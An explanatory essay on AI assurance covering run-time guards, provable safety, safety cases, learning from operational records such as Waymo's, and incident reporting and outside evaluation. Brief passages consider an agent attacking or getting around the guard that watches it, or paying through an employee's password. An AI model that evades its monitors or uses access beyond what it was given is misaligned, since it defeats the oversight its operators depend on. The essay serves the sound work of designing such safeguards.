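If tests cannot show that a language model is safe enough, engineers can try to depend less on the model. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) tells policymakers to stop pursuing safe AI models and to encourage systems that use AI safely.

### Trusting something simpler than the model

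Bloomfield and Rushby think a trained network is too opaque for its developers to justify a claim of high reliability, however carefully they train it. They would treat the model as untrusted and rely on a simpler external guard to check what it does, a form of run-time assurance.

An airline that uses an AI agent to handle refunds could put a guard, a short conventional program, between the agent and the payment system. The guard would refund only cancelled bookings, never refund the same booking twice, never refund more than the customer paid, and stop at $20,000 a day until a person has reviewed the payments. The agent might still misunderstand a customer or be tricked, but wrong refunds could not cost the airline more than $20,000 a day. Engineers could verify the guard by ordinary methods without understanding the model.

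Many developers instead train safeguards into the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this helps but doubt that anyone can say how much, because such safeguards rely on the model's interpretation of the situation, and one error in it can make both the model and its safeguards fail.

A guard also needs a safe state to fall back on. A train can stop, the refund agent can hold the refund and pass the customer to a person, and a programming agent can work on a copy of the code that nobody uses until reviewers approve it. In such cases, a few measurements may be enough to tell whether the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with a nuclear reactor, whose protection system monitors pressures, temperatures and flows without modelling the core in detail.

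A public chatbot has no state that is always safe. Even refusing to answer could be the worst response to a parent whose child is choking. Its guard would also have to recognise harm in ordinary text. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when someone asks for help rewriting a passage, the guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist. They conclude that general rules in a guard cannot provide assurance, because applying them requires an accurate model of the world, which probably only another AI could build. Their approach therefore supports strong claims about agents with limited powers but only weak ones about chatbots.

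Unlike aviation's monitors, a guard for an AI agent might have to withstand an attack by the system it watches. A model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra might get around a guard on an ordinary office server, so engineers would have to make the guard secure as well as correct.

### Better instructions, or a proof

A guard can enforce only the rules someone has written, and Zietsman found that people often leave important things out of the instructions they give AI systems. He had five AI models score 34 sets of instructions against seven principles of his own. Thirty-two scored below 50%, and none stated when it should expire or be reviewed.

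Zietsman would have instructions lapse when conditions change, unless the people using them could show that they still applied. This reverses the usual assumption, as aviation does for its software tools. Whoever writes the instructions would also list the assumptions behind them. Instructions written for a hospital's nurses, for example, would lapse if the hospital opened the system to patients.

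Zietsman accepts that complete instructions do not guarantee that a model will follow them, and claims only that a stated expiry condition gives people a reason to look again. He also admits that it is circular to design a scoring scheme and then use it to show that a gap exists. Nobody has yet shown that low-scoring instructions lead to more failures. Complete instructions can also be wrong, as Boeing's requirements for MCAS were. Zietsman's checks take little enough effort to be worth doing, but they can provide little of the assurance that pre-deployment testing cannot.

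*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a far more ambitious approach. It combines a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model. The proof might rule out a harm or put an upper limit on its probability.

Suppose an AI controls the outlet valve of a tank that bursts above 10 bar, and can move the valve once a minute. According to the world model, the pressure rises by at most 2 bar a minute with the valve shut and never rises with it open. If the verifier proves that the AI always opens the valve above 8 bar, the pressure can never exceed 10 bar in the model. The proof covers every sequence of events in the model, including those no tester would think of. But if a fault elsewhere in the plant can raise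 the pressure by 5 bar a minute, the tank may burst even though the proof is correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative". In their paper on how AI assurance might go wrong, they list eight steps of safety engineering and find only three in this proposal. The search for hazards, the check that the requirements deal with those hazards, and the overall safety argument are missing or at best implicit. The objection is strong because aviation's known software failures have come mostly from wrong requirements, and proofs would strengthen verification, which aviation already did well.

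Guaranteed safe AI seems most promising for jobs like the tank, where engineers can measure the surroundings and describe them with equations. The world model for a public chatbot would have to predict what millions of people might do with its answers.

### Writing the whole argument down

A developer who combines guards, proofs and tests still has to explain why they are enough together. An assurance case, or safety case, is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts as claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

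For the refund agent, the main claim could be that wrong refunds will never cost the airline more than $20,000 a day. Three smaller claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the guard | A list of all connections to the payment system, and attempts to pay without the guard | Could the agent use an employee's password? |
| The guard stops at $20,000 a day | A proof about the program that keeps the daily total | Does the total return to zero if the guard restarts? |
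| The agent cannot change the guard | Access settings, and attempts by security testers | Could a later update give the agent access? |

If all three hold, the main claim follows. Bloomfield and Rushby want the conclusion of every step to follow from its supporting claims in this way. They also want authors to record each doubt and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk, so reviewers can see which objections the authors considered.

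General-purpose models make such arguments harder. According to Lee and colleagues, traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Recent AI safety cases therefore often make other claims, such as that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, or that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm.

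A claim that a model can't do something is only as strong as the evaluators' attempts to disprove it. It may also fail for the next model, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's successors on AISI's hardest test network.

Outside review can help find weak steps in an argument. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an argument about the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed that argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the exchange.

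A safety case can hide danger if nobody seriously challenges it. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the main dangers. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

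Even a careful case may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as reminders of how badly such assessments can fail. Strigini (2025) gives a simple calculation. Suppose that an argument puts the chance of an accident at one in ten million per mission, and that assessors are 90% confident in it. If it is wrong, the chance could be as high as one in 100. The overall chance is then

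0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in 1,000. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A stricter proof inside the same argument would hardly change the result, but a record of safe operation could.

### A little more exposure at a time

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much reassurance such a record can give. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the software in a fleet of driverless vehicles has no dangerous fault, but don't know how often such a fault would cause an accident. The table shows three possibilities for a fleet that stays the same size and does the same driving.

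| Chance per year that a fault, if present, causes an accident | Chance of an accident in year 1 | Chance in year 2, after a clean year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 51% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

A fault that appears often would almost certainly have appeared in the first year, and a very rare one probably won't appear in the second. The middle row is the worst case. After one clean year, the engineers can therefore put the chance of an accident in the next year at no more than 2.6%, however often the fault tends to appear. Before the first year, they could only say that the chance of an accident that year was below 10%.

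They can use the same reasoning to decide how fast to expand. With 92% initial confidence, a fleet with a clean record can do about five times as much driving as it has already done before the chance of an accident reaches 5%. A growing fleet reaches that point sooner. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. That record would justify ten more years with the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if a factory started adding ten vehicles a month. Adding only three a month for the first year would extend the ten months to about 15.

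The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to building confidence this way from tests and accumulated experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts the method if there are good grounds for the initial confidence. They agree with him that the earliest users face the most risk, but think this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

No developer could claim to be 92% confident that a public chatbot will never give a dangerous answer. Bishop and colleagues' method can be extended to software with a small failure rate, but the developer would still need good reason to believe the rate was small. Even without such a reason, a gradual release can expose common failures while few people are using the system.

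### What driverless cars have shown

In 2016, two researchers at the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, supporting a rate no higher than that takes

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

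without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not do this much driving before they put the cars on sale.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven almost that far by carrying passengers. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but even the 95% upper confidence limit would put the crash rate at about a seventh of the human one.

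This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have caused much less serious harm than average drivers, but it does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The human comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with a federal regulator and methods other researchers have reviewed.

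Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, based on a safety case rather than the crash record. It then uses the crash data to check whether this process works. General-purpose AI developers could follow the same order, but would find it harder to get comparable data. Police and hospitals record serious crashes, while nobody systematically records the harm that follows from a chatbot's answer.

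Changes to a system also weaken its record as evidence of safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that moves to an easier setting, where 9% of situations are difficult instead of 14%. After 200 situations without a failure in the new setting, assessors could be 84.4% confident that the vehicle was safe enough. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from the old setting would raise this only to about 89.9%, and more would add almost nothing, because the assessors' initial assumptions limit how much the old evidence can raise their confidence.

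*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that statisticians have extended the method to software updates that assessors have grounds to believe are improvements. It is hard to argue that a retrained language model is an improvement, because it may have become better at most things but more dangerous at a few.

### Harms that cannot be tried on a small scale

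A gradual release limits harm only if the harm grows with the number of users. If a driverless taxi crashes, the company can take the others off the road. But if one of a chatbot's first thousand users learned from it how to make a dangerous virus, the small size of the trial would not limit the outbreak. A developer also cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the weights.

The absence of reported harm may also mislead the developer. Someone could act on the model's help months after the trial ended, and a trial with trusted customers would include few of the people most likely to misuse the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say society cannot rely on recovering from failures with irreversible consequences. They suggest watching for near misses and other early warnings instead, so that people can act before the first catastrophe.

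### Inspectors and incident reports

Aviation has long collected reports of near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives its penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. After an accident, the NTSB, which neither regulates airlines nor builds aircraft, investigates and publishes its findings. The FAA can then order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

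How much this helps depends on how many different faults there are. Bloomfield and Rushby use Koopman's example of two systems that each fail seriously about once in a million uses.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each fault causes a failure | Once in 100 million uses | Once in 100 billion uses |
| Share of faults seen after a billion uses | Nearly all | About 1% |

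If engineers fixed every fault they had seen, System 1 would almost stop failing, while System 2 would fail nearly as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to behave like System 2, so that minor failures become rarer as models improve but serious ones persist. Their view may be too pessimistic, because retraining a model on one failure can also correct similar failures that nobody has reported. But developers would have to measure that effect before relying on it.

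Outside evaluators can look for problems before anyone reports them, and their access to AI companies improved in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, except where it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, which may publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

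These evaluators are more independent than the manufacturers' employees who do much of the FAA's checking. But they work by agreement with the companies they examine, whereas the NTSB has legal powers to obtain evidence. A company could narrow or end an agreement when an evaluator's findings became damaging to it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories that develop the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. First reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These developers must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The reporting deadlines apply to serious harm, while aviation's confidential system also collects mistakes that hurt nobody. Evaluators inside AI companies could help fill that gap if they could search company records for near misses and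 publish what they found.
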